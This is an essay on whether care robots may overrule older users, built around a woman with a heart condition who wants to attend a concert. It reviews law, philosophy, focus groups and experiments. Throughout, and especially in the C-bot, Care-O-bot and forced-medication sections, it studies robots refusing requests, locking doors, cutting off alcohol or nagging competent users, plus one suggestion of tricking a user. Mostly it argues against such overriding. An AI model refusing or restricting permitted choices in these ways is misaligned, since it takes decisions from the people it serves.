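Restraint includes restricting someone's movement even if they don't resist, so locking the front door while Marta napped would count. A carer may restrain a person who lacks capacity only if the carer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. Locking Marta in to avoid a risk of 1 in 22,000 would hardly be proportionate even if she did lack capacity.

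### Supported decision-making

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all areas of life. Legal capacity is the right to make decisions that others must recognise. It differs from the mental ability to make decisions, which the English Act tests. The convention committee's *General comment No. 1* (2014) interprets Article 12 as forbidding states to take decisions away from people who fail such a test. The committee objects that states apply these tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests are based on a presumption that assessors can accurately judge the inner workings of the mind.

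The committee wants states to provide support instead. A person might choose someone she trusts to help her decide, ask for explanations in plain language, or record her wishes in advance. If nobody can establish what she wants despite significant efforts, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their view of her best interests. States must also provide safeguards against supporters threatening, deceiving or manipulating her, but these safeguards must respect her right to take risks and make mistakes.

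This is the committee's interpretation of the treaty, and English law still uses a capacity test. But the committee hasn't softened its position. Its recommendations to North Korea, compiled by the International Disability Alliance (2025), include abolishing guardianship and all forms of substituted decision-making.

The two approaches lead to the same result for Marta as she is now, because she can decide without help. They also overlap for someone who struggles to decide, since the English Act requires carers to help her and, if that fails, to consider her wishes. But once help has failed, an English carer may act against her stated wishes if doing so is in her best interests, whereas the committee wouldn't allow this.

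The committee's approach is appealing when a person only needs things explained twice. It is harder to apply when a confused person demands something she has never wanted before. A supporter might decide that the demand doesn't express her real will, but that requires judging her state of mind, which the committee objects to in capacity tests.

### Dementia, confusion and chest pain

Suppose Marta has early dementia and by Saturday has forgotten Friday's conversation about her heart. The care worker explains the risk again in simple words, and Marta replies that she knows she could have another heart attack but wants to hear the singer. Under the English Act, she needs to retain the information only long enough to make the decision, so she very probably has capacity. If she insisted after every explanation that she had never had a heart attack, she would probably lack capacity, because she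 couldn't weigh the most important fact.

Even then, the care worker wouldn't automatically have to keep Marta at home. She would have to consider Marta's past and present wishes, feelings and values, and whether something less restrictive would work. If Marta had always loved music, it might well be in her best interests to go to the concert with someone beside her.

Acute confusion, which doctors call delirium, comes on within hours or days, often because of an infection or a new medicine. Marta might, for example, be in the hallway at three o'clock on Thursday morning with her coat on, insisting that the concert is about to start. Mill makes an exception for delirium, and the English Act covers temporary impairments as well as permanent ones. A carer may gently keep her indoors and should get medical help quickly, because sudden confusion can be a sign of serious illness. The Act also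 requires the carer to consider whether and when Marta is likely to regain capacity. The concert isn't until Saturday, so the decision about going can wait, and Marta can make it herself if her mind is clear by then.

Suppose Marta is competent, but her chest begins to hurt as she reaches for the door on Saturday. Her earlier decision was about a small risk and doesn't cover this one. She would be in danger at home too, so she needs an ambulance whether or not she goes. Her carer should stop her long enough to say that this could be a heart attack and that waiting could kill her.

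Pain and fear can cloud a person's thinking, but they don't prove that she lacks capacity. Marta might say that it is only indigestion, and she could be right, but neither she nor her carer can tell by guessing, and she could die if she is wrong. Feinberg's standard would require her choice to be much more clearly voluntary than it needed to be before the pain began. The carer could ask her to speak to the ambulance service before deciding.

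If Marta then understands that she may be dying and still refuses help, the English Act gives the carer no power to hold her. Hard paternalists have a much stronger case here than before the pain began, because she could die and the carer would be taking only an evening from her. A carer who respected her refusal could still go with her, carry her heart spray and keep asking her to let someone call an ambulance.

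### Danger to other people

The harm principle allows restrictions that protect others. If Marta drove to the concert after several fainting spells, she could kill a cyclist. That risk might justify keeping the car keys from her, but not keeping her at home, because she wouldn't endanger anyone else by taking a taxi.

Her daughter might say that she is harmed too, by a night of worry. Mill accepts that people often cause others pain while pursuing legitimate aims, but denies that this is always a reason to interfere. If a relative's worry were reason enough, adults with anxious families would have little freedom.

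A heart attack would also cost the health service money. Feinberg uses public costs like this to defend some safety laws without appealing to the good of the people they restrict. One example is a law requiring walkers to wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Arneson, who is sceptical, imagines walkers who fully understand the danger and have insured themselves against the costs, and hunters who wouldn't feel guilty about shooting one by accident. He thinks the law would still be sensible, which suggests that its main purpose is to protect the walkers from themselves. If a carer told Marta to stay at home to save the hospital money, we might likewise suspect that the main purpose was to protect Marta from herself.

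### Can Marta ask to be stopped?

In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others in advance to hold her to a decision even if she later protests. A common example is a patient with bipolar disorder who asks her doctors to treat her during her next manic episode, even if she refuses at the time. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be untied.

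Suppose that in January, after a frightening night, Marta tells her daughter, "If the robot ever advises me not to go out, don't let me go, whatever I say." On Saturday she says she has changed her mind.

On Arneson's account, Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty includes the power to limit one's own later choices, as people do when they sign contracts, so it supports the January instruction. Mill is more cautious. He argues that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up all his future liberty, and liberty was the reason for respecting his choice. Marta is giving up only a few evenings, and Mill thinks people should generally keep their engagements with each other. But an engagement usually matters because someone else is relying on it. If Marta cancels this one, her daughter loses nothing that she had a right to.

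Ulysses had good reason to distrust his later self, because he knew that the Sirens' song would overpower his judgement. A patient who has had several manic episodes may have similar reason to distrust their judgement during the next one. Marta has recovered from a fright and wants to go out. Nothing overpowered her judgement between January and Saturday. Her daughter could remind her of what she said and ask what has changed, but should accept the answer.

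English law fits this conclusion. If Marta lost capacity, a written statement of her wishes would count in deciding what was in her best interests, but it wouldn't let anyone restrain her while she could still decide for herself. The UN committee instead thinks that the person writing an advance directive should specify in it when it takes effect and when it ends, and that neither should depend on a finding that she lacks mental capacity. Marta could therefore write, for example, that she can cancel the instruction at any time by telling her daughter.

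She could also ask her daughter or the robot for something milder, such as waiting ten minutes before booking a taxi for any trip that goes against medical advice. That would protect her from acting on a sudden whim, and she would still get to the concert.

### May a helper simply decline?

Marta's daughter might say, "I won't stop you, but I won't drive you either." Mill would allow this, because he thinks people may avoid someone whose conduct they disapprove of if they think it necessary for their own good. Marta's daughter may therefore stay at home if she couldn't bear to spend the evening watching her mother for signs of pain. But if she would happily drive and refuses in order to make her mother give in, she is trying to control the decision, although Marta can still call a taxi.

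What a helper vouches for also matters. A doctor who prescribes a drug takes responsibility for the treatment, so Feinberg's doctor can decline to prescribe something harmful, however much the patient wants it. But someone who books a taxi doesn't certify that the passenger's heart is healthy, and a care worker whose job is to help a client get about doesn't endorse every trip.

How much a refusal restricts someone depends on her alternatives, as with the taxi. Mill similarly argues that a tax meant to discourage drinking is a prohibition for people who can't afford the higher price.

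Suppose Marta used a wheelchair and couldn't leave home unless the robot helped her down the front steps. A refusal would then keep her at home, so calling it merely declining to help would be misleading. She also lives there on the understanding that she will have help when she wants to go out. A human care worker who refused, with no colleague to take over, would be overriding Marta just as much. It is less clear whether the English Act would count a bare refusal as restraint, because its rules apply to someone who "does an act".

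Some refusals would still be reasonable. If the steps were icy and the helper might drop Marta, the helper could decline, because the danger would come from the help itself. But if the helper would take her down the same steps to see her cardiologist, the steps aren't the reason for refusing.

A care worker might also sincerely feel she can't take part in something she believes could kill Marta. (Whether a robot could have such an objection is a separate question.) She could ask a colleague to take over, but only if she asks early enough for the colleague to arrive before the concert. If she doesn't object until Marta has her coat on and nobody else can come, she should help Marta down the steps.

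## Does it matter that a robot, not a person, does the overruling?

In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* (2022), the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho argues that what he calls the equivalence thesis is false, using mainly cases of paternalism as examples. The thesis holds that the same moral reasons apply to humans and robots in the same circumstances, so whatever is permissible for a human carer is permissible for a robot. If Marta were delirious at three in the morning, a care worker could gently keep her indoors for her safety, and the thesis implies that a robot could do the same.

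The thesis is attractive if a moral agent is anything whose behaviour has effects that people can judge right or wrong. A robot could then pass a moral Turing test by behaving so well that nobody could tell its conduct from a good person's. Some writers expect robots to behave better than people and become our guardians, stepping in when we are about to harm ourselves. Ho accepts this minimal definition of a moral agent for the sake of argument, but considers only robots that aren't persons, meaning they have no feelings, consciousness or sense of self.

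### Reasons that only people have

It often matters who acts. Ho imagines an obese seven-year-old whose mother or doctor might force him to lose weight. Both have the same reasons concerning his health and his freedom, but his mother has a further reason because he is her son. Ho argues that simply being human gives a person a further reason of this kind, even towards a stranger:

1. People are by default participants in relationships with one another. They expect goodwill, and they respond with gratitude when they get it and resentment when they don't. The philosopher P. F. Strawson called these responses reactive attitudes.
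2. Reactive attitudes give people reasons to act. Someone who sees a stranger in trouble has reason to show concern and offer help, even if the stranger says she doesn't need it.
3. A person therefore has a reason in favour of some paternalistic acts, besides the good they would do. Ho calls it a human-relative reason.
4. A robot that isn't a person has no feelings, and so no reactive attitudes. It isn't a participant in these relationships and lacks the human-relative reason.
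5. Whether an act is permissible depends on the balance of all the reasons for and against it. A person may therefore have enough reason to overrule someone when a robot doesn't.

Let *W* be the strength of the reason to protect someone's welfare, *A* the strength of the reason to respect her autonomy, and *H* the strength of the human-relative reason. If reasons simply add up, a person may interfere when *W* + *H* > *A*, but a robot may interfere only when *W* > *A*. The difference between them therefore matters only when

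*W* ≤ *A* < *W* + *H*.

Keeping Marta at home would spare her a risk of about 1 in 22,000, so *W* is tiny. Her daughter could stop her only if *H* were enormous, but an *H* that large would also let strangers stop one another from doing almost anything. If Marta faced certain death, a hard paternalist might think that *W* alone outweighed *A*, and then the robot could stop her too. Ho's argument applies to cases in between, and he doesn't say how common those are.

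It is also unclear how much force the human-relative reason can justify. Ho describes a woman, Jane, who has fallen on some stairs and waves away a stranger who offers her a hand. Ho thinks the stranger may still express concern and ask again, but admits that pulling her to her feet would be less appropriate. The example therefore supports asking again much more strongly than it supports overruling someone's choice.

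Ho's other main example does involve force. Tom is seriously ill and in great pain, and after thinking it through he has decided to end his life. In one version robots stop him, and in the other a passer-by called Rachel stops him after failing to talk him out of it. Ho supposes that both interventions are justified but finds the robots' more awful. Rachel acts out of care. Tom can resent her, and his anger may bring him some relief, whereas resenting a robot is pointless because it has no will.

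However, Ho also says that the proper target of Tom's resentment is the people who deployed the robots. Tom still has no one in the room who can listen to him, explain themselves and perhaps apologise. Marta would have the same problem if a robot stopped her. She could argue with her daughter and later forgive her, but she could hardly do either with the robot's manufacturer.

Rachel's care may also make her less blameworthy. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, argues that paternalists act out of concern for the person they interfere with, and that this softens the insult and partly excuses them if they were wrong to interfere. In one of his examples, a man buys up all the local stock of his brother's favourite cigarettes because the brother is trying to quit. A robot feels no concern, so that excuse wouldn't apply to it. But an excuse only reduces the blame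 for a wrong act, so Fox's argument doesn't show that a person may do something a robot may not.

### Ho's answers to objections

A robot may be the better rescuer, for example when the rescue is dangerous. Ho agrees that this could outweigh the human-relative reason and make a robot's intervention more justifiable than a person's. But he regards this advantage as a fact about particular robots in particular situations, like some bystanders' ability to swim, whereas people in general have the human-relative reason.

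Some owners grow close to their robots, as they do to their pets. Ho replies that a robot, unlike a dog, has no emotions and can't be loyal. An owner may choose to treat her robot as a person, much as someone may choose to adopt a child, but people have relationships with each other without having to choose them. If she welcomes the robot's interference, it isn't against her will, so it isn't paternalism. Marta may well be happier to take advice from a robot she is fond of than from a neighbour, but her fondness doesn't entitle the robot to overrule her once she has said no.

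One objection is that a robot can perhaps pass on the care of whoever provided it. Ho imagines a father who buys the best available care robot to look after his daughter. He thinks she could reasonably feel her father doesn't love her enough, unless he has a good reason for not looking after her himself. Relatives of older people often do have a good reason, such as a job in another city, so the objection is stronger in home care than in Ho's example.

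A critic could also say that if a robot behaves exactly as though it had goodwill, it has goodwill. Ho answers that such a robot ought to count as a person, and his argument doesn't apply to persons.

Ho makes a parallel argument about blame. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's account, in which blaming someone means judging that her actions have damaged your relationship with her. A passer-by who takes sides in a couple's quarrel is meddling, but she may complain if they are shouting in a shared space. Ho thinks that a robot that blames people is always meddling, because it has no relationship with them to damage. If Marta came home at midnight without having phoned, her daughter might fairly reproach her, but on Ho's view the robot would be meddling if it did the same.

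### Should these robots ever overrule anyone?

Liedo argues that robots for competent older people should never act paternalistically on their own. Her example is a robot with the information that its user should avoid salt. The user may forget, persuade herself that she isn't that ill, or decide not to look after herself in this way. Liedo thinks a relative might be justified in trying to make the user give up salt, but that stricter standards should apply to a robot.

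One of Liedo's reasons is that users of these robots are competent, and being old doesn't change that. She says this kind of robot is no longer suitable for a user who loses capacity. But the presumption of competence protects Marta from her daughter as much as from the robot, so it doesn't show that being overruled by a robot is different. It also doesn't settle what the robot should do if Marta becomes delirious one night, before anyone can replace it.

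Liedo also relies on Ho, whom she takes to have shown that paternalism is permissible only within a certain kind of relationship, which a robot can't have. For example, a parent may forbid a child to eat too many sweets, but it is less clear that a stranger may. Ho's own claim is weaker. He says that people have an extra reason to interfere, but allows that a robot's paternalism could sometimes be justified without it. Strangers also have this extra reason, so the example of the sweets doesn't illustrate it.

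Even between people, closeness may not make paternalism more acceptable. In *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Bengtson and Midtgaard consider the argument that people have stronger reasons to look after those they love. They point out that a therapist also has strong reasons to protect a patient, without being close to the patient. Love may also bring a stronger duty to respect the other person's autonomy. Someone might object more if her partner signed her up for a gym than if her doctor did. Bengtson and Midtgaard suggest that paternalism seems more acceptable in close relationships partly because people assume consent or a shared project.

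Their argument concerns autonomous adults, so it doesn't apply to the child and the sweets. If they are right, the robot's lack of a relationship with Marta matters less than Liedo thinks, but only because even her daughter's relationship with her does little to justify overruling her.

Liedo's remaining, practical reason is that the user still has relatives and health professionals, who should handle any conflict between her autonomy and her wellbeing. This would be a good reason to keep the decision away from a robot even if the equivalence thesis were true. But it applies only if the robot can reach someone in time, which a robot that can make phone calls usually can.

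Liedo does let a robot take part in paternalism that people have decided on, if their decision meets the ethical standards for human paternalism. Suppose the robot rings a care worker at three in the morning. She speaks to Marta, concludes that she is delirious, and tells the robot to keep the door shut until she arrives. The care worker made that judgement and must answer for it. The same exception wouldn't allow Marta's daughter to tell the robot to refuse the taxi on Saturday, because sending the order through a robot can't justify something she had no right to do herself.

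### Whose paternalism is it?

By Dworkin's definition, a paternalist acts on a belief about what is good for someone else. If robots have no beliefs, somebody else must be the paternalist when a robot overrules its user. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) use the term "robot-mediated paternalism" because people designed the robot to behave as it does. The term covers any action that involves a robot and is intended to benefit a user who doesn't know the action's aim or doesn't want it.

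This definition is much broader than Dworkin's. It could cover a robot that suggests healthy recipes to someone who doesn't want them, or one that gives Marta a warning she didn't ask for, even though neither robot takes away an option. So it is more useful for finding out who decided what than for judging which acts are wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues describe María, whose situation is a little like Marta's. A stroke has affected her memory, sight and balance, and she refuses to let a nurse visit. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she doesn't want it. If he imposes it on her, its mere presence is paternalistic, and so is each alert it sends without her consent. Matthew may be responding to a real danger of another stroke, or he may be overprotective because of prejudice about her new impairments. Ghosh and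 colleagues want mother and son to decide together, but leave open what should happen if the two can't agree.

Some disability scholars object that other people often supervise or "save" disabled people simply because they are disabled. One of them, Ashley Shew, uses "technoableism" for the assumption that disability is a problem for technology to fix. Liz Jackson coined "disability dongle" for an impressive device that doesn't meet disabled people's needs. One example is a stair-climbing wheelchair, which leaves buildings as inaccessible as before.

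This criticism changes how the earlier case of Marta looks. She uses a wheelchair and depends on the robot to get down her front steps. With a ramp, she might not need the robot's help, and its refusal wouldn't keep her at home. A ramp wouldn't help with every task, though. Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care sometimes involves overriding a person's decision, for example to keep someone with dementia safe. They plan a checklist to help designers identify who holds power over the design, how those people decide what benefits the user, and how the robot can interfere with her.

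Asking experts or other stakeholders how a robot should behave doesn't remove the problem. In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, Coggins and Steinert (2023) point out that the chosen group may impose its own idea of good behaviour on everyone else. For instance, a company could build a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, and a medical robot could order patients to lose weight without consulting them. A vote among users isn't a complete answer either, since the minority would have to live with rules they had rejected.

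The designer's influence is easiest to see in a case from the philosopher Jason Millar's *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*. Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic, has broken her pelvis and an arm. She rents a care robot, C-bot, so that she can go home early from hospital. Within a week she is asking it for more and more alcohol, which she would fetch herself if she were not injured. One afternoon it calculates that she has passed its programmed safety limit and tells her that it has cut her off.

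Millar argues that the paternalism is in the robot's code and settings. The designers may fear a lawsuit, worry about Mia's health or disapprove of heavy drinking. Mia sees the robot as stopping her from living as she normally does at home. Refusing her alcohol isn't clearly safe either, because she could suffer withdrawal symptoms. A home-care nurse would normally advise her to drink less but wouldn't ration her alcohol, so Millar thinks Mia should be able to set the robot's limit, with or without expert advice.

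He accepts one safeguard, mainly to protect the designers from liability. The robot could ask Mia to do something about as demanding as getting up to fetch a drink, and refuse to serve her if she failed. This treats the robot as a substitute for the abilities she lost when she fell. It should do roughly what she could once have done for herself, so it should not bring her a drink when she would have been too drunk to reach the kitchen. By that standard, the robot should be no harder for Marta to use than the telephone she would otherwise use to call a taxi.

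If the robot is seen as a substitute for the user's own abilities, it also has less reason than a person to withhold help on grounds of conscience. A care worker may sincerely object to an outing, but a robot that isn't a person has no convictions to violate. Its manufacturer might object to helping, but the manufacturer chose to sell a product that people rely on to leave the house.

Sometimes a user can change a device's settings only through a human gatekeeper. In an article for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), Millar imagines Jane, who is dying of cancer and wants her implanted defibrillator switched off so that it won't give her a painful shock as she dies. Her doctor refuses because he thinks switching it off would amount to assisted suicide. Millar argues that such gatekeepers can be as problematic as people who come between a patient and the person she has chosen to speak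 for her. He also warns engineers against "accidental paternalism", since they make a moral decision whenever they decide who can change a setting.

Many people think it matters who owns the robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll with 325 responses about two patients, one who wants alcohol and one who wants junk food, against their doctors' advice. More than three-quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half did if someone else owned it. When asked directly whether ownership should matter, they were evenly split. A hospital that lends someone a wheelchair doesn't get to choose where she goes. Similarly, owning a robot may entitle the hospital to take it back, but it is hard to see why it would entitle the hospital to decide what the patient drinks.

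### Is a life saved worth the same whoever saves it?

Marta would keep her life whether a robot or her daughter saved it. Ho can accept this because he thinks the benefit counts equally in both cases. But anyone who wants to forbid robots from ever overruling people must explain why letting someone die would be better than letting a robot save her.

A robot might also be less biased than a relative, since it wouldn't feel guilty if the user had a heart attack and could apply the same threshold for intervening to everyone. But if a manufacturer set that threshold too low because it feared lawsuits, its robots would interfere needlessly with thousands of users, whereas an overprotective daughter would interfere only with her mother.

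A robot's interference might also be less humiliating. Turner (2024) argues in *Paternalism at a Distance* that paternalism by the state is less likely to stigmatise people than paternalism between individuals, because a general law doesn't single anyone out. A robot that followed one simple rule for all its users might have a similar advantage. Marta's robot doesn't, because its decisions depend on her own pulse and medical notes. Turner adds that a government must reassure citizens that it doesn't look down on them. A company might find that harder to do after locking someone's door.

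Fox suggests that disrespect stings more when it threatens a relationship the person values, which gives some support to the idea that a relative's interference hurts more. Marta might therefore mind less if a robot stopped her than if her daughter did, though she would still miss the concert. Experiments comparing robot and human nurses would be better evidence for this than a philosopher's guess. Developers of bathing robots similarly claim that their machines give older people more privacy and independence, according to Robohub's *Balance of privacy and control key to acceptance of robot bath assistants*. But someone can want a robot's help with a bath without wanting it to decide whether they have one.

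### Which arguments forbid it altogether?

| Argument | What follows for a robot acting on its own |
|---|---|
| People have a reason to interfere that robots lack | It needs stronger grounds than a person would |
| Paternalism is permissible only within a relationship that robots can't have | It may never overrule anyone |
| The user is competent | It may not overrule her while she has capacity, but nor may a person |
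| Other people can handle the conflict | It may not overrule her if it can reach someone in time |
| The people behind the robot are the real paternalists | They must be able to justify what it does |
| Other people supervise disabled people without good reason | Its designers need better grounds than the user's disability |

Only the claim about relationships implies that a robot may never overrule anyone. Suppose Marta is delirious and about to walk out into freezing weather in her nightdress, and neither her daughter nor the emergency services answer. A robot that held the door shut would probably save her life. Letting her go because the robot has no relationship with her would be a strange way to respect her, especially as she doesn't understand what she is doing. Ho's weaker claim is more plausible here, since it allows the danger to outweigh the objection to being overruled by a robot.

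On Saturday evening, the difference between robots and people hardly matters, because neither may overrule Marta.

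## What do older people, carers and the public want the robot to do?

Designers can't learn what users would accept from arguments about what a robot may do, so researchers have asked older people, carers and members of the public how a robot should respond when someone turns down its help or advice. Their scenarios involve drinks, falls, medicines and therapy sessions rather than concerts, so applying the answers to Marta takes some care.

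### The ACCOMPANY focus groups

ACCOMPANY was a European research project to develop a home robot for older people who were becoming frail but had no significant cognitive impairment. Its robot, a Care-O-bot, could move around the house, fetch things and give reminders. Two of the project's ethicists, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, drew up a framework of six values to guide the design. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) lists them as autonomy, safety, enablement (helping someone gain or regain abilities), independence, privacy and social connectedness. Sorell and Draper ranked autonomy above the other five.

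They had reached this ranking by philosophical argument, so the project then tried it out on the kinds of people the robot would affect. Researchers held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK with 55 older people, 30 informal carers (mostly relatives) and 37 or 38 paid carers (the project's reports differ by one). The groups discussed four invented people who have a Care-O-bot:

- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and ignores the robot's suggestions that she walk more.
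- Frank, 89, has one friend to talk to about fishing. His daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online fishing forum, but he isn't interested.
- Nina, 70, has been rude to people since her stroke. Her robot won't help her until she says "please" and "thank you".
- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and gambles online. He doesn't want the robot to tell his daughters-in-law when he falls.

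*What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, by Draper, Sorell and colleagues, reports that the older participants usually wanted the robot to respect the person's wishes, even if other people disapproved or were inconvenienced. One French participant said that if older people "say no it should be no". Participants looked for a compromise where they could, such as letting Marie watch her television programme first and go for her walk an hour and a half later.

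Participants also distinguished encouragement from prevention. Many thought it acceptable to put some pressure on Frank to try the forum, as long as he could stop if he didn't like it. One participant would have gone beyond persuasion to manipulation, tricking him into seeing the forum by pretending to press the wrong button. People disagreed more about Nina's robot. A British participant thought that making her say "please" for a cup of tea was infantilising, whereas the Dutch groups were more willing to let the robot encourage politeness.

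Safety was the main exception to autonomy. Louis had recently spent several hours on the floor, unable to get up, and had developed a bladder infection. All three kinds of participant mostly wanted the robot to call for help in that situation, even though he had told it not to, but they disagreed on how long it should wait. A Dutch care worker suggested waiting until he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. A British care worker would have told Louis to accept the alerts or lose the support that lets him stay at home.

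This exception does little to justify keeping Marta at home. When Louis is stuck on the floor, an alert brings him help and takes away only some of his privacy. The equivalent for Marta would be calling an ambulance if she collapsed. Stopping her from going to the concert is closer to taking away Louis's walking sticks, which his daughters-in-law did so that he would use a walking frame and be less likely to fall. A Dutch participant defended the daughters-in-law because Louis could still walk. By the same reasoning, the robot could suggest a seat near the exit but couldn't lock the door, because Marta must still be able to hear the concert.

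Even the alert overrides Louis's choice, though, because he is competent and has refused to let the robot report his falls. The participants were stricter with him than British doctors following their guidance on confidentiality would be. Perhaps they thought he would change his mind once he was lying on the floor, in which case the robot could ask him. But many seemed to think it should call someone when he was at serious risk, whatever he said.

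Some older participants assumed that the user had agreed to have the robot, and concluded that she should cooperate with it. Draper and colleagues accept that a provider might reasonably take the robot back from someone who won't cooperate, but they don't think anyone should force her to. They also recognise that she may put up with features she dislikes in order to keep the ones she values. If Marta relies on the robot to call taxis and expects to lose it for ignoring its advice, she may feel pressured into staying at home, however politely it speaks. She may also have agreed to receive advice without agreeing to follow it.

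### Should a robot refuse to fetch a drink?

In *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) look more closely at what the same groups said about Marie, so the results aren't independent evidence. They treat her robot as a "re-enablement coach", which encourages a person to do what she still can instead of doing it for her. Marie's ulcers would heal better if she moved around, but walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling. She ignores the robot's invitations to walk to the window, has it bring her water from the kitchen, and tells the nurse she is moving more. The researchers asked whether the robot should refuse to fetch the water unless she came too.

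Most older participants wanted Marie to stay in control, although they admitted that people don't always make good decisions about their health. One said any adult has a right not to put up with nagging. Every kind of group found reminders useful, as long as they weren't too frequent and didn't interrupt a good film. Participants disagreed more about a robot that urges people to change their habits. A British participant who had spent four months in a chair thought the robot could be more forthright, because someone in that position needs a lot of persuasion to get up.

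People also worried that if the robot refused to fetch the water, Marie might go without and become dehydrated. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to give in. Similarly, if a robot refused to call Marta a taxi, she might hurry to the bus stop instead, which could strain her heart more than the taxi ride.

Overall, participants preferred a robot that obeys. Bedaf and colleagues point out that such a robot could make users less independent later, because someone who never walks to the kitchen may lose the ability to do so. Some paid carers knew this problem from their own work, where clients would tell them that they had paid for help, so the carer should do the job for them.

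It is less clear that the older participants had accepted this consequence. Informal and paid carers brought up independence, but the older people's groups did not. Some older participants might have wanted a stricter robot if someone had told them that Marie might be unable to reach the kitchen in a year. Their answers were also hard to reconcile, because they said that the user should always be in control but also that she should honour an earlier agreement with the robot, even when it seems to nag.

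The sample also has limits. Women made up 79% of the participants, a few dominant speakers kept others from being heard, and recruitment through care organisations and personal networks may have attracted people especially interested in the subject. The argument for a disobedient coach hardly applies to Marta anyway, because getting dressed and going into town is the kind of activity a coach would normally encourage.

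### Refusing therapy in a nursing home

Zhong and Schmiedel studied a planned robot that would remind nursing-home residents of their therapy appointments and walk them to the room. They recruited 23 people: five residents, eight care workers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, participants chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks and explained why. The researchers also ran two focus groups, and in one they used a real robot to show residents how it might behave.

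All the groups thought a resident should be free to refuse therapy. Every group except the residents also stressed that the robot should try to motivate her before accepting her refusal. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". A therapist said that staff always try at least twice, and judge from the resident's reaction whether it is worth saying a little more, but wondered whether a robot could pick up on such nuances.

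The people who asked for more encouragement were therefore not the ones who would receive it. The residents didn't ask for it, although they may not have minded it, and there were only five of them. The groups also had different ideas of respect. Residents associated it with being able to make their own decisions, while two of the three relatives wanted the robot to show some authority, as long as it was polite.

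A therapist's second attempt to persuade a resident isn't a good model for persuading Marta. A resident who says no to therapy may just be tired. Encouragement might help her over a moment's reluctance, and she may be glad later that she went. Marta made her decision days ago and is looking forward to the evening, so encouraging her to stay at home means asking her to give up something she wants.

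Some residents wanted to return to their rooms alone. One care worker objected that some residents can't judge the danger and that staff might not be able to find them afterwards, so "safety comes first". Zhong and Schmiedel advise designers to look for ways to keep residents safe without taking away their sense of independence. For example, if Marta were likely to lose her way after the concert, the robot could offer to book her taxi home in advance.

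Carers and medical staff may also disagree. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which Kim and colleagues gave both groups two dilemmas. The groups reached similar decisions about an older person who doesn't take her medicine despite a robot's reminders. But they disagreed about a robot that films someone in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff wanted to respect a request to stop filming immediately, whereas carers thought they needed to watch to do their job.

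The people who build and buy robots may also have different priorities. In another study that Zhong and Schmiedel summarise, experts from the care-service and care-robot industries ranked technological innovation and benefits to health and labour highest, and autonomy lower. These experts probably have more influence over a robot's design than someone like Marta does.

### Forced medication

Focus groups show how people reason, but not how much each feature of a case affects their judgement. Experiments can measure this by giving similar people slightly different versions of a story. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) used a story set in 2035. A patient refuses medicine, and a doctor orders a nurse to make sure the patient takes it, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. The nurse's own information suggests that the medicine isn't absolutely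 necessary. The nurse is human in some versions and a robot in others, and either forces the patient to take the medicine or respects the refusal.

Participants rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. The researchers report a total of 2,150 participants, but they recruited 2,103 people across the four experiments and analysed answers from 1,883. Two experiments took place in Finnish public libraries and two online. The effect sizes in the table are partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, after excluding variation explained by the other factors. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

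| What else varied | People analysed | Effect of forcing the patient | How far this depended on whether the nurse was a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 135 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Whether the nurse was competent | 981 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Whether the patient died the next day | 267 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Whether the doctor was human or an AI | 500 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

People generally rated a nurse who forced a patient lower than one who respected a patient's refusal. They judged force more harshly when the nurse was a robot. In the first experiment, a robot that used force scored 0.97 points lower than a human who did the same, and in the next two the gap was between 0.56 and 0.70 points. When the nurse respected the refusal, people rated human and robot nurses about the same.

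This pattern fits Ho's claim that people have a reason to interfere that robots lack, but it doesn't show that participants had that reason in mind. Laakasuo and colleagues ruled out some other explanations by showing that the gap remained when the story described the robot as competent, when the patient survived, and when an AI doctor had given the order.

The nurse could respect the patient's refusal only by disobeying the doctor, so the ratings mix opinions about force with opinions about obedience. When the story described a human nurse as incompetent, participants preferred the nurse to follow the order and force the patient. They may have thought that someone who makes constant mistakes shouldn't overrule a doctor. They also approved slightly more of respecting the refusal when the doctor was an AI, which suggests that they gave an AI's medical orders less authority.

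The average age of participants in these experiments was between 29 and 42. The researchers also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, with an average age of 80, after reading them a version in which the robot uses force. The residents mostly reacted with fear and dislike. Many worried so much about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. The few who needed the most care reacted a little less strongly and supposed that they would get used to anything.

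The residents disagreed when asked how they would feel about a human nurse doing the same. Some thought it would be worse, because a person would know what they were doing. Many others said that they could at least ask a human nurse to explain or show some empathy. About two-thirds held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible for what the robot did.

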